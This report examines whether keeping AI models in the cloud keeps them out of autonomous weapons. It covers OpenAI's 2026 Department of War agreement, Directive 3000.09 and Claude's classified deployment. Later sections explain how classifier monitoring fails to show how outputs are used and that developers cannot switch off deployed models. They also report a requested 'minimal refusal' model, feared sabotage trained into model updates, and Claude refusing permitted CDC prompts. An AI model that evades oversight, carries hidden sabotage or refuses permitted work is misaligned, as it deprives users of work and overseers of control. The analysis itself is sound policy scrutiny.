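# Keeping AI Models in the Cloud as a Way to Keep Them Out of Weapons

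## Where AI models run and how weapons use them

Some AI developers and governments try to keep a model out of certain military uses by controlling where it runs. A developer may agree to serve the model only from data centres and never hand over a copy that could run inside a vehicle or a missile. OpenAI took this approach in its 2026 agreement with the US Department of War, reasoning that a model confined to the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon. Governments have tried related methods for decades, limiting who may operate a supercomputer, how fast a satellite navigation receiver may travel before it stops working, and which countries may buy an AI chip. How well these methods work depends on how models run, how a strike unfolds, and what counts as an autonomous weapon.

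### Weights and inference

A model's weights are numbers that its developer sets through training, a long computation that adjusts them gradually until the model's outputs are good. A large language model, the sort behind ChatGPT or Claude, can have hundreds of billions of weights. The weights are stored in computer files, which are the whole model apart from a little code. Anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model.

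Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. The processor does billions of multiplications with the model's weights for each word of an answer, so the weights have to be in memory closely connected to the processor. Nobody fetches them from far away because they would take too long to arrive. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes and would take almost two days to send over a radio link that carries ten megabits a second. A typed question and its answer come to a few kilobytes and cross the same link in well under a second. In practice, then, users either send the question to the model or put the model, ahead of time, where the questions will come up.

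A model's size mostly determines where it runs. Large general-purpose models run in the cloud because serving millions of users takes enormous computing power, Jacob Wentz explains in *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Engineers can compress smaller models, built for one domain, to run on processors such as Nvidia's Jetson, which is small enough for a drone to carry. Edge deployment means running a model on hardware at or near the place of use. Its extreme form is an onboard model, which runs inside the weapon or vehicle itself.

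A copy of a model's weights is exactly as capable as the original and needs no contact with the developer. It still runs if the developer ends the contract or deletes its own files, and the developer has no reliable way to learn how many other copies exist. Encryption and licence checks can make unauthorised use harder, but anyone who obtains the decrypted weights can run the model without them. The copy also lacks much of the safety stack, which is the refusal training, filters, classifiers and monitoring that a developer adds to a model. Only the refusal training is in the weights, and the rest is usually separate software on the server.

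### The places where a model can run

An AI model can run in several places between a developer's own servers and a drone. A commercial cloud is a service that rents out computers in a company's data centres, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's. A classified cloud is much like a commercial one, but it runs in data centres that a government has approved for secret work and cut off from the public internet. A field server is a computer that a military unit takes with it, in a vehicle or a command post. Contracts differ, so the table shows the usual arrangement.

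| Where the model runs | Who holds the weights | Who can see the prompts | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | The developer | The customer and the developer | The developer, at any moment |
| Commercial cloud | The cloud company, on the developer's behalf | The customer; the cloud company and the developer as far as their contracts allow | The cloud company, or the developer through it |
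| Classified cloud | A cleared operator | The government customer and cleared staff | The customer and the operator; the developer only as far as its contract and access allow |
| Field server | The military unit | The unit | The unit |
| Computer on board a drone | The unit, and possibly whoever recovers the wreck | The operator while the link lasts (the inputs are mostly camera images) | The operator while the link lasts; after that, only limits set before launch |

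A classified cloud is technically a cloud, since the weights stay in a data centre and users reach them over a network. But records of secret work cannot leave the secret network freely, so a developer can keep its model in the cloud and still know little about what people ask it to do.

Developers' power to shut off their models is weakening too. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), it calls for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also lists material modification among the restricted actions. If contracts follow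 that wording, a developer that objected to how the military used its model could not withdraw it without approval, and perhaps could not make it refuse more requests either.

### The kill chain and a lost radio link

"Kill chain" is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike on it. The usual American list has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose the target is a tank under some trees, and the weapon is a small strike drone with a camera, an explosive charge and a radio link to its operator.

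Finding the tank means searching satellite pictures, intercepted signals and video from other drones. This can take minutes or hours, and it suits a data centre because it draws on many sources at once. Fixing means establishing the tank's position and confirming that it is a tank, not a wreck or a decoy. A distant computer can help with this too if the tank stays still for a few minutes. Once the tank moves, tracking has to be continuous, but a distant computer can do it as long as the video keeps arriving. In the targeting step, staff choose a weapon, look for civilians nearby, check the strike against the rules of engagement and get a commander's approval. Fractions of a second rarely matter in this step, except in defence against incoming missiles. Assessment comes after the explosion and can nearly always wait.

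Engagement is different, at least towards the end, because final guidance takes many corrections a second, and the computer that makes them should be on the drone or very close to it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres every second. If a picture needs half a second to reach a data centre, pass through a model and come back as a steering command, the drone has flown 14 metres, which is more than the length of a tank.

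If a jammer cuts the radio link when the drone is one kilometre from the tank, with 36 seconds left to fly, what happens next depends on what the drone has on board. With no model, it will probably crash or drift off course. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), call this dependence on a link the "tether" and regard it as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. If the operator has already marked the tank on the screen and the drone carries a small tracking model, the software can keep tracking the tank and steer into it. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office responsible for autonomous weapons policy, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that some Ukrainian weapons can already finish an attack after jamming in the last kilometre. With a more capable onboard model and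 a list of permitted target types, a drone that lost the marked tank could search the area and attack another one.

A model in a data centre cannot contribute during those 36 seconds, however capable it is. But it could already have picked the tank out of a satellite picture, ranked it above other targets and assigned the drone to it. Bondar and Mande call software that does this kind of work across many drones the orchestration layer, and they expect it to eventually make decisions along the whole kill chain.

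### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) sets its rules on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

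Semi-autonomous weapons can use a good deal of automation. Software may find possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide the weapon, so long as a person keeps control over the choice of target. Fire-and-forget missiles can qualify too. In Horowitz's example, a pilot launches a missile at what the pilot believes is an enemy radar, and nobody supervises it after launch. Later in flight, the missile's seeker turns on, detects the radar and guides the missile to it.

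So the jammed drone is semi-autonomous if it continues to the tank its operator marked, even though nobody can call it back. If it looks for a different tank, it is autonomous. It would still be autonomous if it had been ordered before launch to attack "tanks", because a general class of targets, or even one particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group" under the directive.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is intended to do, so two drones with identical software could fall into different categories. Some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

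Neither definition refers to where the computer is. Horowitz told Schneider that a model which runs only in the cloud almost by definition cannot power an autonomous weapon, since effective autonomous weapons generally will not have data links. He made an exception for systems under continuous human oversight, which may cover more weapons than it seems to. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous even if an operator can watch it and override it, provided it can select and engage targets without further input. The directive also provides for networked defence, in which the weapon and the installation it protects are in different places. Such weapons may well have a working link. Bondar and Mande want to extend the definition to any software that selects targets and commands munitions, wherever it runs. The directive currently exempts systems that "are not weapon systems", which might well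 include a program in a data centre that draws up target lists.

The directive does not ban autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, although many people think it does. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The standard is deliberately loose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper in which officials called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. A person has to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but may then let it operate without manual control. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, therefore objects to the common practice of describing a human as "in the loop", which wrongly suggests that somebody watches throughout.

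The more concrete duties concern testing and approval. The department must test both kinds of weapon under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and retest them after software changes. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator, and a drone that has lost its link can only break off.

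Autonomous weapons generally need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for example) against objects. The deputy secretary may also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", though Congress must now be told of any waiver.

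All of this is department policy, which the department can rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Trump, in NSPM-11, ordered it to do so within 90 days, by about 3 September 2026, and to review the text every year after that. No published revision has been found, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use. The law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, but the department could still change the policy without announcing it publicly. DefenseScoop also says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

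The definitions have no special standing outside the United States. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but the Congressional Research Service notes that international forums still have no agreed definition. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross found in 2019 that there was no clear technical distinction between "automated" and "autonomous" systems. A company and a ministry can therefore both promise to avoid "fully autonomous weapons" and mean different things by the term.

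### Five questions for any restriction

The same five questions apply to a limit on a model, a chip or a satellite receiver.

1. What did the restriction bind? It might cover the weights, the hardware, the place of use or the user's conduct. A rule that keeps weights in a data centre leaves the model's outputs free to travel.
2. Whom did it bind? A contract covers the parties who signed it, and an export law covers people within reach of the government that passed it. A rival who builds a similar model independently may be subject to neither.
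3. Who could check? Somebody has to be able to see a breach, and in a classified network or on a battlefield that may be nobody except the user.
4. What could replace the restricted item? The jammed drone needed a small tracking model to reach the tank, and a ban on putting a large language model aboard would have made no difference to it.
5. How long did the restriction hold? Hardware shrinks, rivals catch up and governments rewrite their rules, so a limit that works in one year may be irrelevant a few years later. Even a short delay can be worth having, depending on what people do with the time.

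## OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the US Department of War

OpenAI negotiated its agreement in about three days, while the department was breaking with Anthropic, the rival developer that makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop this demand. On 25 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and they agreed on a rough framework within a day, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on reports in the New York Times and The Atlantic. They were still settling details at 10 p.m. on Friday, almost five hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

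OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand that the military be free to use its models for "all lawful purposes", and in return negotiated the right to build in its own technical safeguards. Altman told employees that OpenAI would decide which models to deploy and where, and would keep them in the cloud rather than on "edge systems", which Fortune (2026) noted could include aircraft and drones. He also said the government would not force a model to do a task it had refused.

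Jake Laperruque, in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026), was puzzled that the department would accept from OpenAI the same limits it had just refused from Anthropic. The agreement's wording partly explains the department's decision.

### The contract language and OpenAI's description of it

OpenAI and the department have not released the full contract. On 28 February, OpenAI published a few clauses and its own account of what the agreement does in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It added two clauses on 2 March, after heavy criticism. The commitments in the clauses differ from those in OpenAI's account.

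| Subject | Contract language OpenAI published | OpenAI's own description |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "All lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols | Three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, no high-stakes automated decisions |
| Autonomous weapons | No use to "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control; testing under Directive 3000.09 | The models cannot power autonomous weapons |
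| Where the models run | None | Cloud only, with no models on edge devices |
| Safety stack | None | OpenAI runs it, at its full discretion, and supplies no "guardrails off" models |
| OpenAI's staff | None | Cleared engineers help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
| Domestic surveillance | Compliance with named laws; since 2 March, no intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data | Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement |

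The cloud-only term, on which most of OpenAI's case about weapons depends, appears only in the right-hand column. It is probably in the contract in some form. OpenAI refers to a "cloud deployment surface covered in our contract", and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 3 March that the agreement allows deployment only in "cloud networks". But there are at least two ways to write such a term. The contract could forbid edge deployment, or it could cover only a cloud service and leave edge deployment to a later agreement, much as OpenAI describes the NSA's position. Under the second version, the two sides could agree to put a model on a vehicle next year without breaching the contract.

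The weapons clause is also much narrower than OpenAI's red line, which bars anyone from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, without exception. The clause applies only where some law or policy "requires human control", and Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. If the department approved an autonomous weapon under that review, its lawyers could argue that no policy requires a human to control each attack, so the clause does not apply. The contract's next sentence requires testing for "any use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", which is strange in an agreement that rules out such use, although it may only restate existing policy.

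The words "direct" and "independently" also leave room for interpretation. *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* is by Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military usage policies. News reports said the Pentagon had agreed to OpenAI's red lines, but Shoker asked, "Or is it that OpenAI agreed to the Pentagon's red lines?" On Shoker's reading, which The Decoder summarises, a company that promises not to "direct" autonomous weapons could still let its model serve as part of one if something else makes the final decision. "Independently" loosens the clause further. A model that sends targets to a hundred drones while an operator watches, able to override it but rarely doing so, is arguably not directing them independently.

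The March additions concern only surveillance, so they did not address any of this. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that only releasing the contract could clear matters up. Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security work, first promised a fuller explanation of the terms but later told a questioner on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Contracts for classified work are seldom public, so the refusal is not especially suspicious, but it means outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for the cloud-only term.

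### OpenAI's argument about weapons

When asked whether the deal would let the department use OpenAI's models to power autonomous weapons, the company said, "we are confident that this cannot happen." Its reasoning can be broken into four steps.

1. A fully autonomous weapon needs its model on board, or at least at the edge.
2. The agreement gives the department no weights for edge devices.
3. So the department cannot power a fully autonomous weapon with an OpenAI model.
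4. OpenAI can verify that the department respects the red lines, because it runs the servers' safety stack, including classifiers that it can update.

Steps 1 to 3 are about location. Their appeal is that they would hold even if OpenAI never looked at any prompts. A drone that loses its link one kilometre from a tank cannot use a model in a data centre, regardless of what the operator intends or the lawyers have decided. Step 4 is about monitoring, which has to cover every misuse that distance does not physically prevent. OpenAI bases its confidence on these steps together with the contract language, existing law and its own cleared staff, but it put the cloud first when it explained why its red lines were more enforceable than Anthropic's.

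The strongest part of the argument is the claim that OpenAI withholds its weights from edge devices, since the company controls the files and need not hand them over. However, the agreement does nothing about the open-weight models OpenAI has published, which anyone can run on their own hardware. The claim that an autonomous weapon needs an onboard model is accurate for a jammed drone, but less accurate for a weapon with a dependable connection, such as a gun that defends a base and receives commands over a cable.

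The conclusion follows if "powering" a weapon means only steering the drone through the last kilometre, but not if it also includes choosing the tank and dispatching the drone, since a model in a data centre can do both.

### A wall or a gradient

During its own negotiations, Anthropic had already considered a proposal for the same arrangement, which would have kept Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. Claude would have pulled together intelligence before an operation but made no decisions to kill, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing The Atlantic. Anthropic turned the idea down after considering it briefly. The Atlantic, as quoted by Transformer, described the line between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient."

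Anthropic's reasoning rested partly on the fact that drones can now connect to one another and, through that network, to distant data centres. Designers build them to work without a connection, but a military will generally want to keep them connected because the strongest models run in the data centres. According to Transformer, drones of the kind used in Ukraine often use a vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card, to judge in a split second whether an object is a target, and leave everything else to the cloud. OpenAI could therefore keep all its models off such a drone and still supply most of the processing behind its attack.

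The other part was moral. Anthropic held that if a model makes battlefield decisions, it makes no ethical difference whether the server is in Virginia or in the war zone. Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and had offered to help the department make them more reliable, but it thought current models made too many mistakes. Moving a model to a data centre does not fix this, since a model that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier will do so wherever it runs.

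OpenAI could fairly answer that a model in a data centre is easier to correct, although it has not put it quite this way. The operator can log what the model did, patch it between missions and switch it off for everyone at once, and a person at least has a chance to check its output before a weapon is used. None of this is possible for a model aboard a drone that has lost its link. Location therefore affects safety, but not in the all-or-nothing way that OpenAI's conclusion requires.

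The Decoder points to the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the programme through which the Pentagon has bought cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since December 2022. The programme is working to move computing closer to the fighting, which would shorten the signal delay between a drone and a server. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a signal needs at least 0.11 seconds to cover the roughly 22,000 kilometres from the Persian Gulf to Virginia and back. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour moves three metres in that time. If the server were 100 kilometres from the drone, the round trip would take a thousandth of a second and the drone would move three centimetres.

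Moving the server forward removes nearly all the delay caused by distance, but a large model still needs the same time to produce an answer, and that may well be the longer delay. The drone also still depends on a radio link, although a nearby transmitter is harder to jam than a distant one. A forward server therefore makes a remote model more useful for tracking and assigning targets, and perhaps for some kinds of guidance, but the remote model cannot replace a small onboard one when the link fails.

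The published clauses define neither "cloud" nor "edge", and some deployments could count as either. For example, a cloud company's servers might sit in a rack in a tent at a forward headquarters, where a cleared operator looks after them and nearby troops reach them over a network. In ordinary military usage this is an edge deployment, because the hardware is close to the place of use, but a lawyer could call it a small data centre. OpenAI describes edge devices as places where "there could be a possibility of usage for autonomous lethal weapons", which suggests that it had drones and missiles in mind more than server racks.

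The programme is evidence that the Pentagon wants cloud computing further forward, but not that an OpenAI model has run on forward hardware, and no public record shows one doing so. The military's plans also suggest that the cloud-only rule, if OpenAI really does keep to it, is probably a meaningful restriction. American forces expect a capable enemy to jam or cut their links, so they want computing that can work without a distant data centre. If OpenAI's models run only in distant data centres, troops will lose access to them when those links fail, which is also when onboard autonomy becomes most valuable.

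### What a classifier can see

OpenAI has to rely on monitoring to catch any weapons use that the cloud-only limit doesn't prevent. A source familiar with the AI companies' negotiations with the Pentagon told The Verge, in reporting quoted by Transformer, that most of the decisions leading up to a strike involve running powerful algorithms in the cloud, even if a local machine carries out the strike. OpenAI's technology could therefore contribute to everything before the trigger is pulled, "with no guarantee a human oversees the final step."

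OpenAI responded by pointing to its classifiers, smaller models that read the prompts and answers passing through the server and flag or block the ones that break a rule. The Verge's source did not think classifiers could do this job, because they cannot confirm that a human reviewed a target before the strike.

An analyst might give the model forty vehicles from a satellite picture and ask it to rank them by military value. In one headquarters, a team spends an hour on the list, checks for civilians and attacks two of the vehicles. In another, a script sends the top ten straight to a group of drones. The classifier receives only the prompt and the answer, which are identical in both cases. It might detect indirect signs of automation, such as a thousand requests an hour in the same format, but an automated feed can also have a harmless purpose.

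Cleared OpenAI engineers might do better than software here, since they can ask how a unit uses the list. But it is unclear how much they could see across the whole department. The Intercept noted that the department employs more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians, and that OpenAI had not explained how its experts would oversee them.

Evidence that a human approved a target also doesn't show how carefully they reviewed it. Laperruque warns of systems with a "human in loop in name only" and gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets. Its users spent less than a minute reviewing each target and said they contributed nothing more than a stamp of approval, but a log of its use would have recorded a human review every time.

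The Verge's source also said that OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to stop an action the government had decided was legal. OpenAI maintains that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. These statements could both be true if OpenAI can design the filters but cannot use them to block operations the government considers legal. Altman's remarks to staff suggest such an arrangement. According to Transformer, he told them that the company does not "get to make operational decisions", and The Intercept, citing CNBC, reported that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the technology.

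Still, OpenAI had negotiated for more than Anthropic, which had no access to its model once it was running on classified networks. In February, OpenAI promised to "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines. By July, however, it was claiming less visibility. Its principles for national security work, published that summer, allow for "highly sensitive environments where our visibility may appropriately be limited." A classified network used to plan strikes seems to be such an environment.

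OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it detected a breach, "as with any contract". But under an ordinary government contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute. OpenAI's contract is an "other transaction agreement", according to HigherGov, a site that compiles federal contract records. Such agreements are exempt from most procurement rules, so OpenAI may have negotiated better exit rights, but it has not published them. Trump's June memorandum calls for contracts that stop vendors from disabling important systems without approval, which could weaken such rights.

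### Whether the contract fixes today's law

Much of the agreement's published language refers to law and policy, and the department writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, which it could later relax. OpenAI anticipated this concern, saying that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the department must keep to the current standards even if they are later loosened.

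The clauses give this only partial support. The sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which does look like an attempt to fix a particular version. But the sentence that restricts autonomous weapons gives no date. It forbids independent direction wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and a reader would naturally take that to mean the policy in force at the time. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Beatrice Nolan in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that "nothing in what they've released would prevent those policies from being changed."

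Mulligan defended the phrase "all lawful use" by saying that OpenAI intended it to mean lawful when the contract was signed. *All Lawful Use*, a long Astral Codex Ten blog post on the dispute, replied that contract law does not usually work this way and that nobody is likely to enforce the provision as OpenAI intended. Parties can agree to apply the law as it stood at signing, and an unpublished clause may do so. If there is such a clause, publishing it would do OpenAI little harm and would answer the critics, so it is hard to understand why it is missing from the excerpts.

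This began to matter within months, when Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June. If the revised version requires less human judgment, OpenAI and the department may disagree about which version the contract refers to. The cloud-only term would be unaffected, since it does not depend on the directive. Limits on where a model runs have the advantage of staying the same when the law of war changes.

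### The records released in September 2026

More of the contract's history came out in September, after The Intercept sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the outlet's report, describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. All four companies had agreed in July 2025 to build prototypes worth up to $200 million each. The contracts include refining frontier models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Autonomous systems were therefore part of the work from the start, although the phrase covers unarmed machines as well as weapons.

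The amendment of 27 February, which opened classified networks to OpenAI's models, confirms that company engineers will work inside the military, as OpenAI's public statement about cleared engineers suggested. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands and theatre components, the parts of the armed forces responsible for a particular region. OpenAI's staff may therefore be close to operations, even if its model weights are not. The contract describes the engineers' job as helping government employees use the system, rather than policing its use.

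The same amendment contains a section called "System Oversight", which may well explain what OpenAI can monitor, but the government redacted all of it. The Google and xAI documents contain no such section. This comparison is limited because The Intercept had not yet received those companies' agreements for classified networks.

The most disputed finding concerns the safety stack. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a version of the contract labelled P00003 required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The text defined these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates." A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

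OpenAI denies accepting the phrase. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the released document appeared to be an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the signed agreement omits it. The Pentagon also said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Some days after that, the lawyer said that it was not the final text and that the correct one would follow. The 27 February amendment has a section under the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all of that section's text.

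The denial may be true, since drafts are sometimes misfiled and both parties to the contract give the same account. Either way, the documents show what the department wanted. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thought that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards". That may overstate the problem. The public version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for an airstrike, so any model meant for military planning has to refuse less, and OpenAI could still run classifiers around it. But a model with few refusals relies more on those classifiers, which cannot detect how an answer is used after it leaves the server.

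### The cloud-only term in late 2026

As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the cloud-only term still stands. OpenAI has not announced that it dropped the term, but it has stopped mentioning it in its main public statements on the subject.

On 8 July OpenAI published *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) with its new principles, which it said applied to its existing work with the Department of War. The document repeated the three contractual restrictions, on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but did not mention the cloud. Evans gave The Intercept the same three restrictions in September. In late November Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still treated the July list as current and also did not mention where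 the models run.

The three restrictions may omit the cloud because they concern what people may do with the models, while OpenAI always presented the cloud as a means of enforcing them. Yet the July principles also discuss enforcement. They mention usage restrictions in contracts, specifications of model behaviour, audit logs and misuse classifiers, but not keeping models off edge devices, which OpenAI had presented in February as a main reason to trust the deal.

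The principles instead require human judgment. OpenAI will not support systems that choose and attack targets by themselves unless people have given suitable authorisation and set the systems' operating limits. But appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action." People must decide what type of target the system may engage, for how long and over what area. Targeting-related uses are not automatically prohibited, but they require closer scrutiny.

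A drone ordered to attack any tank it finds within a ten-kilometre square over the next twenty minutes is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. It might still be acceptable under the July principles, since a human has set the type of target, the time and the place. OpenAI says the principles are consistent with its contractual ban on directing autonomous weapons. That can be true if the contract is stricter than the principles, or if "direct" has the narrow meaning that Shoker suspected.

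The principles alone would also not stop OpenAI from supplying a model small enough to run on that drone. Only the cloud-only term would do that, and the agreement that contains it may not last long. HigherGov lists its potential end date as 15 June 2027.

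## Claude on classified military networks

Claude ran on classified American military networks more than a year before OpenAI's models did, and it ran in a cloud from the start. According to sworn evidence from Anthropic's later lawsuits against the Department of War, a developer can do almost nothing to a model in such a cloud once the customer has installed it.

### From Anthropic to the Maven Smart System

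Anthropic supplied Claude to the military through Amazon Web Services, which runs classified data centres for the government, and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, under a partnership announced in November 2024. Amazon's classified cloud hosted the model, and analysts used it through Palantir's software. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's two cases.

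Palantir's best-known military product, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to automatically detect objects in drone video. The system now combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar tracks and written reports on one map, and lets staff turn a detected object into a proposed target and match it with a weapon. Vision models find the objects. A language model such as Claude reads the reports, answers questions about the data and helps draft and rank lists. Maven was already useful without Claude. In 2024, before the partnership began, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found that an Army corps using Maven could match, with about 20 people, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

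Claude Gov had weaker protections than the public Claude. On the commercial service, Anthropic's safeguards check for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The remaining protections were the model's training and a usage policy, which allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department used the model.

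### No kill switch

Most of the technical evidence comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Ramasamy said Anthropic's role in a deployment is limited to providing the model to the department or its main contractor. After that, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the prompts. The model does not change on its own, because its weights stay fixed. Anthropic also cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the cloud provider and the department both test before approving it for operations. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also cites Ramasamy's testimony that Anthropic cannot push an update without the Pentagon's knowledge and action.

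Anthropic repeated these points on 22 April 2026 in a 96-page filing with the federal appeals court in Washington, partly to answer the judges' questions. Newsday reported that Anthropic told the court it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on classified military networks. According to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*, the company has no visibility, no technical ability to intervene and no kill switch, and the Pentagon can test each model before deploying it.

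Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these claims, but they have held up well. The government offered no evidence against them in the California case. Its lawyers eventually told the District Court that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

Anthropic can switch off a model when it controls the service. In June 2026 the US authorities ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, a model it had released to the public days before. Sekulich (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns* that the company said it had to "abruptly disable" both Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every customer. Claude Gov was also in a cloud, but the department and its contractors, not Anthropic, controlled access to it.

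Anthropic did keep one form of control, because refusal training is part of the weights. The appeals court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin's order describes one such case in 2025, when the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But trained refusals work the same way wherever the weights are, including on a drone, so they are not a reason to keep a model in a data centre. The classified cloud protected Claude's weights from thieves and foreign armies but gave Anthropic hardly any control over the department.

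### The supply-chain-risk designation

The government's contrary claim came from Emil Michael, who was also the department's negotiator. In a four-page memorandum of 2 March 2026, he warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a declaration of 17 March, he called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A second declaration, one week later, omitted this claim and covered only the risk from model updates. From then on, the government mainly argued that Anthropic might deliver a new version with sabotage trained into it.

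That is at least technically possible, because nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave, and a test can miss behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. However, the same worry applies to every supplier of large models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Its remaining objection was distrust of Anthropic in particular. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

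Michael also complained about a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. A commander might well find that intolerable in the middle of an operation. But the call would have been a contractual duty, and Anthropic could not have stopped the department from going ahead without it.

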